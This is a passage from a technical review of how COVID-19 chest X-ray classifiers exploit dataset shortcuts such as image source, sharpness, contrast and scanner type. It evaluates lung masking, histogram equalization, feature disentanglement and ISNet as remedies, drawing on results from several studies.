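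To check whether the networks relied on the shape of the hole, they covered the lungs with rectangles instead. The results on PadChest did not change significantly, which suggests that the networks did not. They also repeated the experiment after applying CLAHE to the PadChest images and again found no difference.

The rectangle test is only partly reassuring, because it used images with the lungs hidden, whereas in a masked image the edge of the mask surrounds everything the model sees. PadChest was also a favourable dataset for the test, because the researchers had hand-labeled 1,115 of its images to train their segmentation network. They found RSNA harder to segment and thought poor masks might explain some of the variation in its results. RSNA supplies all the normal images in COVIDx, so if mask quality differed between RSNA and the other sources, it would also differ between diagnoses.

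Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues ran the same test on the combination most like the early COVID-19 datasets, with positives from Cohen's collection and controls from CheXpert. Hiding the lungs made little difference to the score. The network had also done well with the lungs alone, so it could separate the two groups using either the lungs or the rest of the image.

### Texture and grey levels

Dack and Dai tried to find out what the networks were using by scrambling the images. In one test, they cut each image into patches and shuffled them, which destroys the layout of the chest but keeps the fine detail within each patch. In the other, they shuffled all the pixels individually, which also destroys the texture and leaves only the histogram.

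| ResNet-50 trained on | Lung crops | Heart and lungs only |
|---|---|---|
| Intact images | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Shuffled patches | 0.978 | 0.961 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.625 | 0.578 |

Shuffling the patches hardly changed the scores, so the network did not need an intact image of the chest. Shuffling the pixels lowered the scores a lot, but they stayed far above 0.25. Dack and Dai had already given every image the same average brightness and spread of grey levels, so the network must have used finer differences in the shape of the histogram. Equalization should remove much of that cue, though they did not test it. In the images of the heart and lungs, the number of black pixels also reflects organ size, so not all of the 0.578 comes from brightness.

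The equalization methods described earlier leave texture largely intact, so the result for shuffled patches is more worrying. Dack and Dai also tried to disrupt the texture during training by randomly adding noise, blurring, sharpening and changing the contrast, but the scores fell only to 0.983 for the lung crops and 0.973 for the heart and lungs.

They conclude that intensity and texture drive the bias and that anatomical structure is "largely irrelevant". The first claim is well supported, but the second is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.886 on outlines. The images more likely contain several cues that are each nearly sufficient, so removing one lowers the score only slightly if the others remain.

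Another of their tests suggests that fine texture isn't essential. The ResNet-50 still scored 0.937 when they shrank the lung crops to 32 by 32 pixels. At that size each pixel covers roughly a centimetre of the chest, so most of the fine grain and compression marks are averaged away, leaving mainly the broad pattern of light and dark and the rough shape of the chest.

### Detectors for sharpness and contrast

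These experiments show that a source signal exists, but they don't connect a particular image property to the COVID-19 label. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) made that connection for sharpness and contrast in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They built networks, called "shortcut detectives", that each responded to one of the two properties.

They took 46,894 X-rays with no reported disease from MIMIC-CXR and randomly split them into two equal groups. To make a sharpness detective, they changed the sharpness of every image in one group and trained a network to tell the groups apart. Because the split was random and no image had reported disease, the altered sharpness was the only reliable difference between the groups. They trained the contrast detectives in the same way.

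Each detective then had to pass two tests on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital system. The infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals and the same months, so their images should not have differed in sharpness or contrast. In the first test, the detective's AUC for separating the two groups had to be close to 0.5, the level expected by chance. This checked that it wasn't responding to the disease. In the second, the researchers altered the sharpness or contrast of one group's images, and the detective had to separate the groups almost perfectly. Across five network designs, the AUCs on the unaltered images were between 0.47 and 0.56, and every detective separated the groups perfectly after one was altered.

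The researchers then ran the detectives on other COVID-19 datasets. An AUC far from 0.5 in either direction means that the property differs between positive and negative images:

| Dataset | Sharpness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (11 hospitals in the Valencia region) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC (archive from many institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |

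In COVIDx, a network trained without any COVID-19 images could rank a positive above a negative 84% of the time by responding to sharpness. This probably underestimates how useful the cue is, since a model trained on COVIDx could learn the exact differences in that dataset.

Zhang and colleagues describe the other three datasets as free of these shortcuts. Their own rule counts any AUC significantly different from 0.5 as a shortcut, and all three would fail it because the samples are large enough to make tiny differences significant. But the sharpness detective in the table scored 0.56 on the supposedly clean Henry Ford images, so deviations of that size mean little. The Valencia and MIDRC images come from many hospitals and must vary in sharpness, but a detective can't use that variation to separate positives from negatives if it is spread evenly across both.

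The COVIDx scores may still partly reflect disease. Haze hides the edges of blood vessels and could make a lung look less sharp. The test on the Henry Ford images makes disease unlikely to be the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out some contribution, because COVIDx compares COVID-19 with many normal chests, and published cases may show unusually severe disease.

The researchers also trained one diagnostic model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images. The COVIDx model had an AUC of 1.00 on its internal test and 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three datasets. The Henry Ford model had 0.78 internally and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. The training sets were of similar size but differed in much more than sharpness and contrast, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap those two properties caused.

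Zhang and colleagues ran the detectives on whole images without equalizing their contrast. Equalization would probably have weakened the contrast cue but not the sharpness cue.

### How little blur it takes

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, tested directly whether a network would use a difference in blur as a shortcut. They had X-rays of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure from a single hospital, and had already cut off the black borders and equalized the contrast. They then applied a Gaussian filter, a common way to reduce noise, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weight of a neighbour at distance d is proportional to:

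exp(−d² / (2s²))

A larger s gives the neighbours more weight and makes the image blurrier. If s is measured in pixels, a filter with s = 0.4 gives each pixel's original value 84% of the weight, and one with s = 0.5 gives it 62%. A person would struggle to see the difference in an ordinary X-ray, but a network distinguished images put through these two filters with an AUC of 0.98.

The researchers then applied one filter to every training image of a patient with heart failure and a different filter to every other training image. They trained a network on these images to diagnose heart failure and tested it on images where the filter was unrelated to the diagnosis. Without a filter shortcut in training, the AUC for heart failure was 0.82.

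| Filter settings (s) | AUC for naming the filter | AUC for heart failure after training with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.53 |

With the two easier shortcuts, the network learned almost nothing about heart failure that it could use on the test images. This evidence is unusually clean because the training patients stayed the same and only the blur changed. The result also shows that a network will use such a cue in images with equalized contrast.

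The study has two problems, neither of which affects the finding for the easiest shortcut. First, it gives no unit for s. If the unit is pixels, a filter with s = 0.1 or 0.2 would change an image by far less than one grey level, and a network should not be able to tell those two settings apart. Either the unit is something else or the settings contain a mistake. Second, for the hardest shortcut, the study reports the drop from 0.82 to 0.62 as non-significant (p = 0.23), although the 95% ranges of the two scores don't overlap.

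In COVIDx, any consistent difference in sharpness between RSNA and the other collections would match the diagnosis almost as closely as the filter does, so the filter's perfect match with diagnosis is less artificial than it may look.

### The machine and its software

Many of the differences in blur between hospitals' images come from the X-ray machines, which process every picture before anyone sees it. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of the machine from the effect of the hospital in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*.

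They collected 924 X-rays from two Spanish hospitals that used the same model of Fujifilm machine. The second hospital also had machines from Carestream and General Electric (GE). The machines process images differently, and the GE machine also has a different response function, which relates the amount of radiation reaching the detector to the pixel value. The GE machine's function is linear, so doubling the radiation doubles the pixel value, while the other two machines' functions are logarithmic, so each doubling adds the same amount.

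The researchers trained a VGG16 to detect COVID-19 on 300 Fujifilm images from the first hospital. They tested it on four sets of 94 images, half of them COVID-19:

| Test images | What differs from the training images | Loss in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm, first hospital | Nothing | – |
| Fujifilm, second hospital | Hospital | 0.098 |
| Carestream, second hospital | Hospital and image processing | 0.189 |
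| GE, second hospital | Hospital, image processing and response function | 0.335 |

On the GE images the network did no better than chance. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues conclude that the response function was the main obstacle to generalization, followed by image processing and then differences between the hospitals.

The evidence for that ranking is weak. Only one machine had a linear response, and its image processing also differed from Carestream's, so the response function may not explain all of the extra loss of 0.146 between those two machines. The test sets are small, and the second hospital may have used its machines for different kinds of patients.

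If the ranking is right, histogram equalization looks fairly promising. A linear and a logarithmic response differ by a tone curve that keeps the grey levels in order, and equalization can cancel that kind of difference. The researchers had only rescaled the pixel values to between 0 and 1, which doesn't correct the curve. Equalizing the images might have recovered much of the loss on the GE machine.

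The losses in this study also aren't evidence of a shortcut. All the training images came from one model of machine, so nothing in training linked a machine with a diagnosis. The losses came from images that looked unlike the training set. The stronger evidence of a source signal is that the network's features differed more by make of machine than by disease, even though it was trained to recognise COVID-19. When the researchers grouped the test images by how similar their features were, they got one cluster for each make. Fujifilm images from the two hospitals were mixed together, and COVID-19 images were not separated from controls. The same clusters appeared after cropping to the middle of the image, so metal side markers were not responsible.

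Other networks show a similar tendency. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public image models by checking which chest X-rays each one treated as most alike. The models' agreement depended more on the dataset and the view than on the medical findings.

Developers could in principle balance their training data so that each make and setting of X-ray machine appeared equally often among positives and negatives, but they often lack the records to do this. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) points out that PadChest lists the manufacturer but not the processing algorithm, which can vary between machines from the same company. The owners of public collections also shrank the images and adjusted their contrast in different ways before releasing them, and *Limitations of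 Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* warns that most did not document these steps.

Even a complete file record can miss image differences that affect a model. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) examined CT scans, which a computer reconstructs with either a soft or a sharp setting. Scans with the same file label for this setting had very different effects on an AI system, while a measurement taken from the pixels identified the setting with an AUC of about 0.95. A classifier trained on scans from three manufacturers also separated soft from sharp scans by a fourth, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98. If X-ray sharpness works the same way, a model that had learned to associate it with COVID-19 would also apply that association to images from machines absent from its training data.

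## Does the fall in accuracy show that the shortcuts were gone?

A fall in accuracy doesn't show that the shortcuts were gone, because preprocessing can lower a model's score in other ways. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same fall. Masking cut Teixeira and colleagues' best F1 score for COVID-19 from 0.94 to 0.83, and they considered the lower score more realistic and closer to human performance. Swaraj, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?*, listed "low performance on segmented dataset" as a limitation of that study. They also favour masking, because their heat maps showed networks using areas outside the lungs, and they report a precision of 95.21% for their own masked model. But neither a heat map of an unmasked image nor a high or low score on masked images can show what a network will use once the background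 is gone.

### Three reasons for a lower score

Accuracy may fall because preprocessing removed a shortcut the model had relied on. It may also fall because preprocessing removed signs of disease along with the background, or because it made the images harder to learn from, either through faulty masks or through large black areas unlike anything in the photographs on which most of these networks were first trained.

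These explanations predict different results:

| Effect of preprocessing | Internal score | External score | Other expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a shortcut | Falls | Stays the same or rises | Little change where every source supplies both labels in equal proportion |
| Removes signs of disease | Falls, perhaps only slightly | Falls | Radiologists also do worse on the processed images |
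| Makes learning harder | Falls | Falls | Better masks or more training reduce the loss |

A model might also lose a shortcut and some real signs of disease at the same time, and its external score could then rise or fall.

The predictions for external tests assume that the researchers preprocess the new images in the same way as the training images. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained a DenseNet-121 on full X-rays from PadChest and tested it on images that showed only the lungs. The AUC was near or below chance for pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue and fluid around the lungs. Networks trained on lung-only images did well on them, so the images still contained useful information. The COVID-19 researchers mostly avoided this mismatch by training new networks on masked images.

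### How much of a lower score can still be a shortcut

Suppose all the positives come from source A and all the negatives from source B. A model can identify the source of 99% of the images from each before preprocessing and 90% afterwards. If it labels only the images it assigns to A as COVID-19, its accuracy falls from 99% to 90%. Preprocessing removed some of the source signal, but the model's remaining performance still comes entirely from the shortcut.

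The score falls further if the sources overlap. If 20% of the positives also come from B, the model catches 90% of the positives from A and only 10% of those from B:

sensitivity = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Specificity is still 0.90, so the balanced accuracy is 0.82. More generally, let d be the share of images from each source that the model assigns correctly, p the share of positives that come from A, and q the share of negatives that come from A. The score of a model that uses nothing but the source is:

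balanced accuracy = 0.5 + (p − q) × (2d − 1) / 2

If p and q are equal, the score is 0.5 however well the model recognises the source. In the example with 20% overlap, a model that identified the source correctly only 79% of the time would have a balanced accuracy of 0.73, the same as the pooled results for human readers in the Cochrane review imply. A score close to human performance therefore does not prove that a model is diagnosing disease.

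Of the 2,678 images that Teixeira and colleagues collected, 678 came from sources other than RSNA, and 503 of those showed COVID-19. A program could label as COVID-19 every image it didn't recognise as coming from RSNA. If it recognised RSNA images as well as VGG16 did, with equal precision and recall and its mistakes spread evenly, its F1 score for COVID-19 would be about 0.80 on full images and 0.63 on masked ones. VGG16's actual diagnostic scores were 0.94 and 0.83.

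This suggests that VGG16 was using more than the difference between RSNA and the other sources. It may have detected real signs of COVID-19, or it may have learned differences among the smaller sources. The estimate also depends heavily on which images the program mistook for RSNA. If nearly all of them were images without COVID-19, the program's score on masked images would rise from 0.63 to 0.84, about the same as VGG16's.

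### Why an internal test can hide the loss of disease evidence

When a dataset contains a strong shortcut, a model can lose most of the signs of disease and still do almost as well on its internal test. Suppose the signs of disease alone would give an AUC of 0.70, and the source signal alone would give 0.90. If the two clues are independent and their values follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups, their combined AUC is easy to calculate. An AUC of 0.70 corresponds to 0.52 standard deviations on a bell curve, and 0.90 corresponds to 1.28. The squares of these numbers add up:

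√(0.52² + 1.28²) = 1.38

This corresponds to an AUC of 0.92, which would fall only to 0.90 if preprocessing removed every sign of disease but left the source signal intact.

*Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* contains a striking example. The researchers trained a version of COVID-Net from scratch on several altered copies of COVIDx and tested each network on images altered in the same way:

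| Images | Accuracy | Share of COVID-19 cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Lungs only | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Lungs blacked out | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Lungs covered by rectangles | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The network found 94% of COVID-19 cases without the lungs and 87% with them. The test set had only 100 COVID-19 images, so the difference is seven images. But if deleting the lungs entirely has so little effect on the internal score, that score can't show whether masking has deleted part of them.

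*Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays* raises a fair objection to experiments of this kind. A neural network is so flexible that, if researchers delete the relevant part of an image, it may learn small quirks of the dataset that it would not otherwise use. A high score on images with the lungs removed therefore doesn't prove that a network ignores the lungs when they are visible.

If a mask removes some of the signs of disease, however, the network may rely more on any source signal that remains in the visible part of the lungs. Masking could then make a model depend more on shortcuts, even though it removes several of them.

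### What masks remove from the lungs

Masks tend to miss the parts of the lungs that look least like clear lung. One is the area behind the heart, which many hand-drawn masks leave out. Teixeira and colleagues found that their U-Net excluded this area even in Cohen's images, although their hand-drawn masks included it. A mask that stops at the diaphragm's visible edge also leaves out the lung behind the top of the diaphragm.

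Dense consolidation, where fluid and cells have replaced the air in the lung, is a more serious problem. If the segmentation network leaves it out, the masked image shows a smaller lung that looks healthier than the patient's real one. These errors would remove the most evidence from the images of the sickest patients, although the odd shape of the mask could become a clue to the diagnosis.

Some figures fit this concern. The U-Net in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* missed 3.2% of the lung pixels in 100 NIH images but 8.1% in 206 images from Cohen's collection, which is mostly COVID-19 cases. Disease may be one reason for the gap, but differences in image quality or in how people drew the reference masks could also account for part of it.

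Masks can also remove useful information from just outside the lungs. Fluid often collects between the lung and the chest wall, for example, and the size of the heart can help a doctor distinguish heart failure from pneumonia.

### Tight and loose masks

Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) tested whether wider masks preserve more of this information. They adapted MedSAM, a general-purpose segmentation model for medical images, to lungs using 292 masked X-rays from an Indonesian hospital, 207 of them from COVID-19 patients. They then masked 10,486 images from the NIH archive. To make a tight mask, they shaved 5 pixels off the edge and expanded the result by 15. For a loose mask, they expanded it by 50.

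They trained a ResNet50 and a DenseNet121 to detect five conditions, using unmasked, tightly masked and loosely masked images. These are the AUCs, averaged over five random splits of the data:

| Finding | ResNet50, unmasked | ResNet50, tight | ResNet50, loose | DenseNet121, unmasked | DenseNet121, tight | DenseNet121, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.801 | 0.811 |
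| Nodule | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.721 |
| Pneumonia | 0.711 | 0.694 | 0.709 | 0.706 | 0.682 | 0.698 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.902 | 0.900 |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.782 |
| Average | 0.794 | 0.786 | 0.792 | 0.783 | 0.777 | 0.782 |

Tight masks lowered the average score by only 0.006 to 0.008, about as much as scores varied between splits. The differences among the five conditions are more informative. The score for pneumonia, the closest of the five to COVID-19, fell the most in both networks, while the scores for masses and nodules hardly fell. With loose masks, most of the drop for pneumonia disappeared.

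All the images came from one archive, so accuracy can't have fallen because the masks hid signs of which collection an image came from. Lettering in the corners is also an unlikely explanation, because even a loose mask should hide most of it. Most likely, the tight masks removed something near the edge of the lungs that helps to identify pneumonia. It could still have been a shortcut, such as a wire or tube that the wider margin brought back into view.

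Another weakness is that Miao and colleagues assigned individual images to the training and test sets at random, so the same patient could appear in both. They argue that the comparison between masks should still hold because every network used the same splits. But an unmasked image shows more of the patient's bones and medical devices, which could make it easier for a network to match the patient to a training image and reuse its label. Some of the fall in accuracy after masking could therefore have come from making this matching harder.

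The researchers also found that loose masks helped ResNet50 recognise normal images. Each image's score for being normal was 1 minus the highest of its five predicted probabilities. With loose masks, ResNet50's AUC rose from 0.772 to 0.791, a statistically significant difference. DenseNet121's fell slightly, from 0.777 to 0.773, so the benefit may not extend to other networks.

### When the loss appears only at a second hospital

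Sutariya and Petersen provide stronger evidence that masking can cost a model useful information, since they kept one image per patient and tested on a second hospital's images. Their comparison covered 11 disease labels and five training runs per method. These are the disease scores at both hospitals:

| Preprocessing | Disease AUC, internal | Disease AUC, external |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.742 |
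| Lung masking | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Lung cropping | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Removing a shortcut should lower the internal score without changing the external score. But masking lowered the external score by 0.046 and the internal score by only 0.005. A developer who ran only the internal test would have concluded that masking was almost harmless.

A simple loss of disease evidence doesn't fully explain this either, because it should have lowered the internal score by a similar amount. The network may have made up for the lost evidence with cues that worked only at the first hospital, as expected from the argument about flexible networks. Or the masks may have been worse at the second hospital. The researchers accepted any mask with an estimated Dice coefficient above 0.7, which allows large errors.

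Cropping used the same masks but lowered the score on the external images by only 0.004. A crop keeps any lung tissue that the mask missed but that falls inside the rectangle, which could explain why cropping did better. But cropping also avoids the black background, so the comparison can't show whether masking lowered the score by removing evidence or by making the images harder to learn from.

Masking made race harder to predict from the network's features at the second hospital, but the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups there barely changed (0.078 without masking, 0.079 with it). Cropping left more information about race in the features than masking did, yet it reduced the difference to 0.068. Making race harder to predict from the features therefore doesn't guarantee that diagnostic performance becomes more even across groups. Similarly, a lower score on a source-identification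 test doesn't guarantee that a model's diagnoses depend less on the source of the image.

Sutariya and Petersen cite *Mask of truth*, by Sourget and colleagues, as finding a similar drop in performance on external data. But Sourget and colleagues ran their external test on full images, even for the networks trained only on lungs. Those networks had an AUC of 0.55 for pneumonia, compared with 0.62 for networks trained on full images. The lung-only networks were tested on a kind of image they hadn't been trained on, so their lower score is poor evidence that masking had removed signs of disease.

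### Which observations would separate the explanations

The most useful comparison would test masked and unmasked models on the same external patients, with images for both labels coming from the same hospitals. Dhont and colleagues did this by testing their COVIDx networks on images from Valencia. Masking slightly lowered the networks' internal scores and slightly raised their Valencia scores, which is consistent with the removal of a weak shortcut.

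Their networks trained in Valencia are a useful control because the positives and negatives came from the same databank. Masking lowered these networks' internal scores too. Differences between collections can't explain that fall, so masking probably removed either signs of disease or local cues, such as equipment around the sickest patients.

The source-swap test that Dhont and colleagues published for unmasked images would be a more sensitive check if researchers repeated it with masks.

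Researchers could separate the effect of lost disease evidence from that of faulty masks by comparing automatic masks with hand-corrected ones, or tight masks with loose ones, using the same patients and networks. Teixeira and colleagues corrected masks by hand to train their U-Net, but their diagnostic experiment used only one set of masks with one margin. They also ran their cross-source diagnostic test only on masked images, so it can't show whether masking helped.

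Radiologists could also read the same X-rays with and without masks. If they did much worse on the masked images, the masks must have removed medically useful information. Sourget and colleagues had a radiology resident read 75 images, 15 for each type of masking, which is too few to measure a modest loss of accuracy. The resident found only 2 of 35 abnormalities in images without lungs, while networks trained on images with the lungs covered by rectangles had an AUC of at least 0.74 for each condition. The networks were evidently using cues that the resident either couldn't see or didn't consider signs of disease.

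*Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays* checked a masked COVID-19 model more directly by comparing its heat maps with Brixia scores, in which radiologists rate the severity of disease in six zones of the lungs. The areas with the strongest signs of COVID-19 contributed most to the network's predictions. This is better evidence than a heat map that only highlights the lungs, because it links the prediction to the location of the disease. But it doesn't rule out a shortcut. Severe disease makes the lung paler on X-rays, so a network that had learned a difference in brightness between sources could highlight the same areas.

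## Did changing the training work better than changing the image?

Two studies directly compared a new training method with masking, and in both, the training method did better on images from new hospitals. But in each study the researchers were testing a method they had proposed themselves, and neither study shows that the models had stopped using an image's source to make predictions.

Feature disentanglement penalises a network for keeping information about an image's source, while the ISNet method penalises it for using anything outside the lungs.

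### How feature disentanglement works

Trivedi and colleagues adapted a method that Ganin and Lempitsky had published in 2015. They took the features that a frozen network produces for each X-ray, as in their source-identification test, and trained a small network on top of them. It has three parts:

1. An encoder compresses the 1,024 or 2,048 features into 64 numbers, called z′.
2. A disease head, which is a logistic regression, uses z′ to predict whether the image is normal, other pneumonia or COVID-19.
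3. A source head, also a logistic regression, uses the same z′ to predict which of the five COVIDx collections the image came from.

Each head has a loss, a number that rises as its predictions get worse. Training adjusts the encoder and the disease head to make this total as small as possible:

E = L_disease − λ × L_source

Because of the minus sign, E falls when the source head predicts the source badly. Training adjusts the source head to raise E, so that it predicts the source as well as it can from the information the encoder has left in z′.

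A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the source head allows this in a single training run. The layer passes z′ forward unchanged. When training works backwards from the losses to find each weight's effect on them, the layer reverses the sign of the gradients from the source head. Suppose raising one encoder weight slightly would lower the disease loss by 3 units and the source loss by 1. If λ is 1, raising it changes E by −3 + 1 = −2, so training raises the weight. If λ is 10, raising it changes E by −3 + 10 = 7, so training lowers the weight, which hides the source better but reduces diagnostic accuracy somewhat.

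Trivedi and colleagues started with λ at 10 and reduced it towards 1 over a maximum of 200 passes through the data:

λ = 10 / (1 + 9 × (t / 200)³)

where t is the number of passes so far. Halfway through, λ is still 4.7. The aim was to remove the source signal early and let the network concentrate on diagnosis later, but they didn't test this schedule thoroughly against others. After each pass, they also held the encoder fixed and trained the source head until it stopped improving, which made the results vary less between runs.

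### Results on the Chinese images

They trained on COVIDx and tested on the Chinese collection. "Processed" again means masked and equalized. The source AUC measures how well a logistic regression could identify the COVIDx collection from z′. The last column is balanced accuracy, which would be 0.33 for guessing among three diagnoses.

| Features and training | Internal AUC | Source AUC | External AUC | External accuracy |
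|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DenseNet121, X-rays** | | | | |
| Original | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Processed | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Original, disentangled | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Processed, disentangled | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| **DenseNet121, ImageNet** | | | | |
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Processed | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Original, disentangled | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
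| Processed, disentangled | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| **COVID-Net** | | | | |
| Original | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Processed | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Original, disentangled | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Processed, disentangled | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

Preprocessing raised the external AUC by 0.03 to 0.10, and disentanglement raised it by 0.08 to 0.13. The internal AUC fell in every case, as expected when a model loses a shortcut.

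Disentanglement outperformed preprocessing by only 0.03 to 0.06, and the advantage depended on the measure. With COVID-Net features, preprocessing was more accurate (0.44 against 0.41).

Combining preprocessing with disentanglement helped only with the X-ray features. It didn't change the AUC with the ImageNet features, and it lowered the AUC from 0.67 to 0.62 with the COVID-Net features. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that preprocessing may remove useful signs of disease. They write that disentanglement improved generalization in all cases, but the AUC fell from 0.63 to 0.62 on processed images with COVID-Net features.

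With preprocessing alone, the AUC for identifying an image's source was 0.80 to 0.88, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 for the frozen features before any training on diagnosis. Learning the diagnosis seems to have made the source easier to identify, which makes sense when diagnosis and source coincide.

The best external AUC was 0.73, which is too low for clinical use. The researchers avoided tuning their design to the Chinese images, so such tuning probably did not inflate the figure. But the figure comes from one external collection, and the small standard deviations (0.04 at most) measure only how much the score varied between training runs.

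### When erasing the source also erases the disease

Disentanglement has a limit that no choice of λ can remove. When each diagnosis comes from only one source, any information about the diagnosis in z′ is also information about the source. In the notation of information theory, where I(a; b) is the amount that knowing a reduces uncertainty about b:

I(z′; disease) ≤ I(z′; source)

If the right side is zero, the left side is too, so an encoder that removes all information about the source must also remove all information about the disease. Haze in the lungs is a real sign of COVID-19, but in this dataset it also helps to predict the source, so the penalty applies to it as well as to a letter in the corner of the image.

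COVIDx is very close to this extreme for COVID-19, which appears in 421 of the 449 images from outside RSNA and in none from RSNA. The penalty interferes much less with separating normal chests from other pneumonia, because an image's source is little help in telling those two apart.

The disentangled model kept some information about where images came from, although its source AUCs of 0.52 to 0.57 were close to chance. With original images and COVID-Net features, its internal AUC averaged 0.92 over the three diagnoses. Its AUC for COVID-19 must therefore have been at least 0.76, even if its AUCs for normal chests and other pneumonia were perfect. The same COVID-19 score would separate RSNA images from the rest with an AUC of at least 0.71. The reported source AUC can still be as low as 0.53 because it gives the 35 images from the Figure 1 dataset as much weight as the 14,863 from RSNA.

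The external result is also hard to interpret because Trivedi and colleagues give only the average AUC over the three diagnoses. A model with an AUC of 0.5 for COVID-19 and about 0.85 for each of the other two would average 0.73, the best score in the table. Disentanglement may therefore have helped the model recognize other pneumonia without helping it detect COVID-19. Their plots of the learned features show that the two became harder to tell apart after disentanglement, which would be consistent with this explanation. A separate external AUC for COVID-19 would show whether its detection improved.

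The method would work better if each source supplied both positives and negatives. If every source supplied them in the same proportions, the encoder could discard information about the source without losing information about the disease, but there would be no source shortcut to remove. The method is therefore most useful when each source supplies both but the proportions differ between sources.

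### Penalising the use of the background

*Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli, 2024) instead introduces ISNet (implicit segmentation neural network), which takes the whole X-ray as input but learns to ignore everything outside the lungs. It needs lung masks only during training and doesn't require information about where any image came from.

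The method uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's score for a diagnosis back to the pixels. Each neuron passes its share of the score, called relevance, back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 5 and three inputs contributed 6, 3 and 1 to its output, they receive 3, 1.5 and 0.5. The general rule is:

R_j = Σ_k [a_j × w_jk / (z_k + sign(z_k) × ε)] × R_k

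Here a_j is the value of input j, w_jk is the weight connecting it to neuron k, z_k is that neuron's total input, and R is relevance. The small constant ε prevents division by zero and reduces noise. Repeating this through every layer produces a heatmap in which pixels that raised the score have positive relevance and pixels that lowered it have negative relevance.

Researchers normally make such heatmaps after training, to inspect a finished network. Bassi and colleagues made them during training and penalised any relevance in the background:

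1. For each image, the program makes one heatmap per diagnosis and ignores the signs, so that positive and negative relevance count equally.
2. It divides each heatmap by the average relevance inside the lungs.
3. It combines the values outside the lungs into one number, r, giving extra weight to the highest ones so that a single letter can't disappear into the average of a large background.
4. It adds a penalty, which at the usual setting works out as ln(1 + r). The penalty is 0 when the background has no influence and rises with r.

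The total loss is then:

L = (1 − P) × L_classification + P × L_heatmap

P is between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the network more resistant to background clues but can slow training. The heatmap loss also includes a term that keeps the relevance inside the lungs within a normal range.

Training has to penalise the heatmap for every diagnosis, not only the winning one, because a side marker could make COVID-19 win by lowering the scores for "normal" and "pneumonia" without raising the score for COVID-19. This slows training as the number of diagnoses grows, though it is manageable with only three. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) later reduced the work to one or two heatmaps per image.

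### ISNet compared with masking

The ISNet study compared three versions of a DenseNet121: a plain one, one that received images masked by a U-Net, and one trained as an ISNet. The researchers first planted an obvious shortcut by adding a geometric shape that matched the diagnosis to the background of the COVID-19 training images. The plain network's average F1 score was 0.775 when the test images had matching shapes, 0.434 without shapes, and 0.195 when the shapes pointed to the wrong diagnosis. In all three tests, the masked network scored about 0.62 and the ISNet scored 0.775, so masking blocked the planted shortcut as well as the ISNet did.

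The researchers also trained the networks without planted shapes and tested them on images from new hospitals. They ran a similar experiment on tuberculosis, training on positive cases from one archive and healthy controls from CheXpert.

| External test | Plain | Masked | ISNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 task, average F1 | 0.546 | 0.645 | 0.773 |
| COVID-19 task, average AUC | 0.808 | 0.833 | 0.952 |
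| COVID-19 images found, of 1,515 | 1,390 | 1,271 | 1,266 |
| Other images called COVID-19, of 1,665 | 751 | 485 | 7 |
| Tuberculosis task, average F1 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.738 |
| Tuberculosis task, AUC | 0.576 | 0.667 | 0.809 |

The ISNet found about as many COVID-19 cases as the masked network and raised almost no false alarms. A better defence against background clues probably can't explain this very large improvement, since both networks ignored the background in the test with planted shapes. Bassi and colleagues suggest that the masked network may have learned from the shape of the lungs. Errors in the U-Net's masks on unfamiliar images could also have made it less accurate, whereas the ISNet needs no mask at test time.

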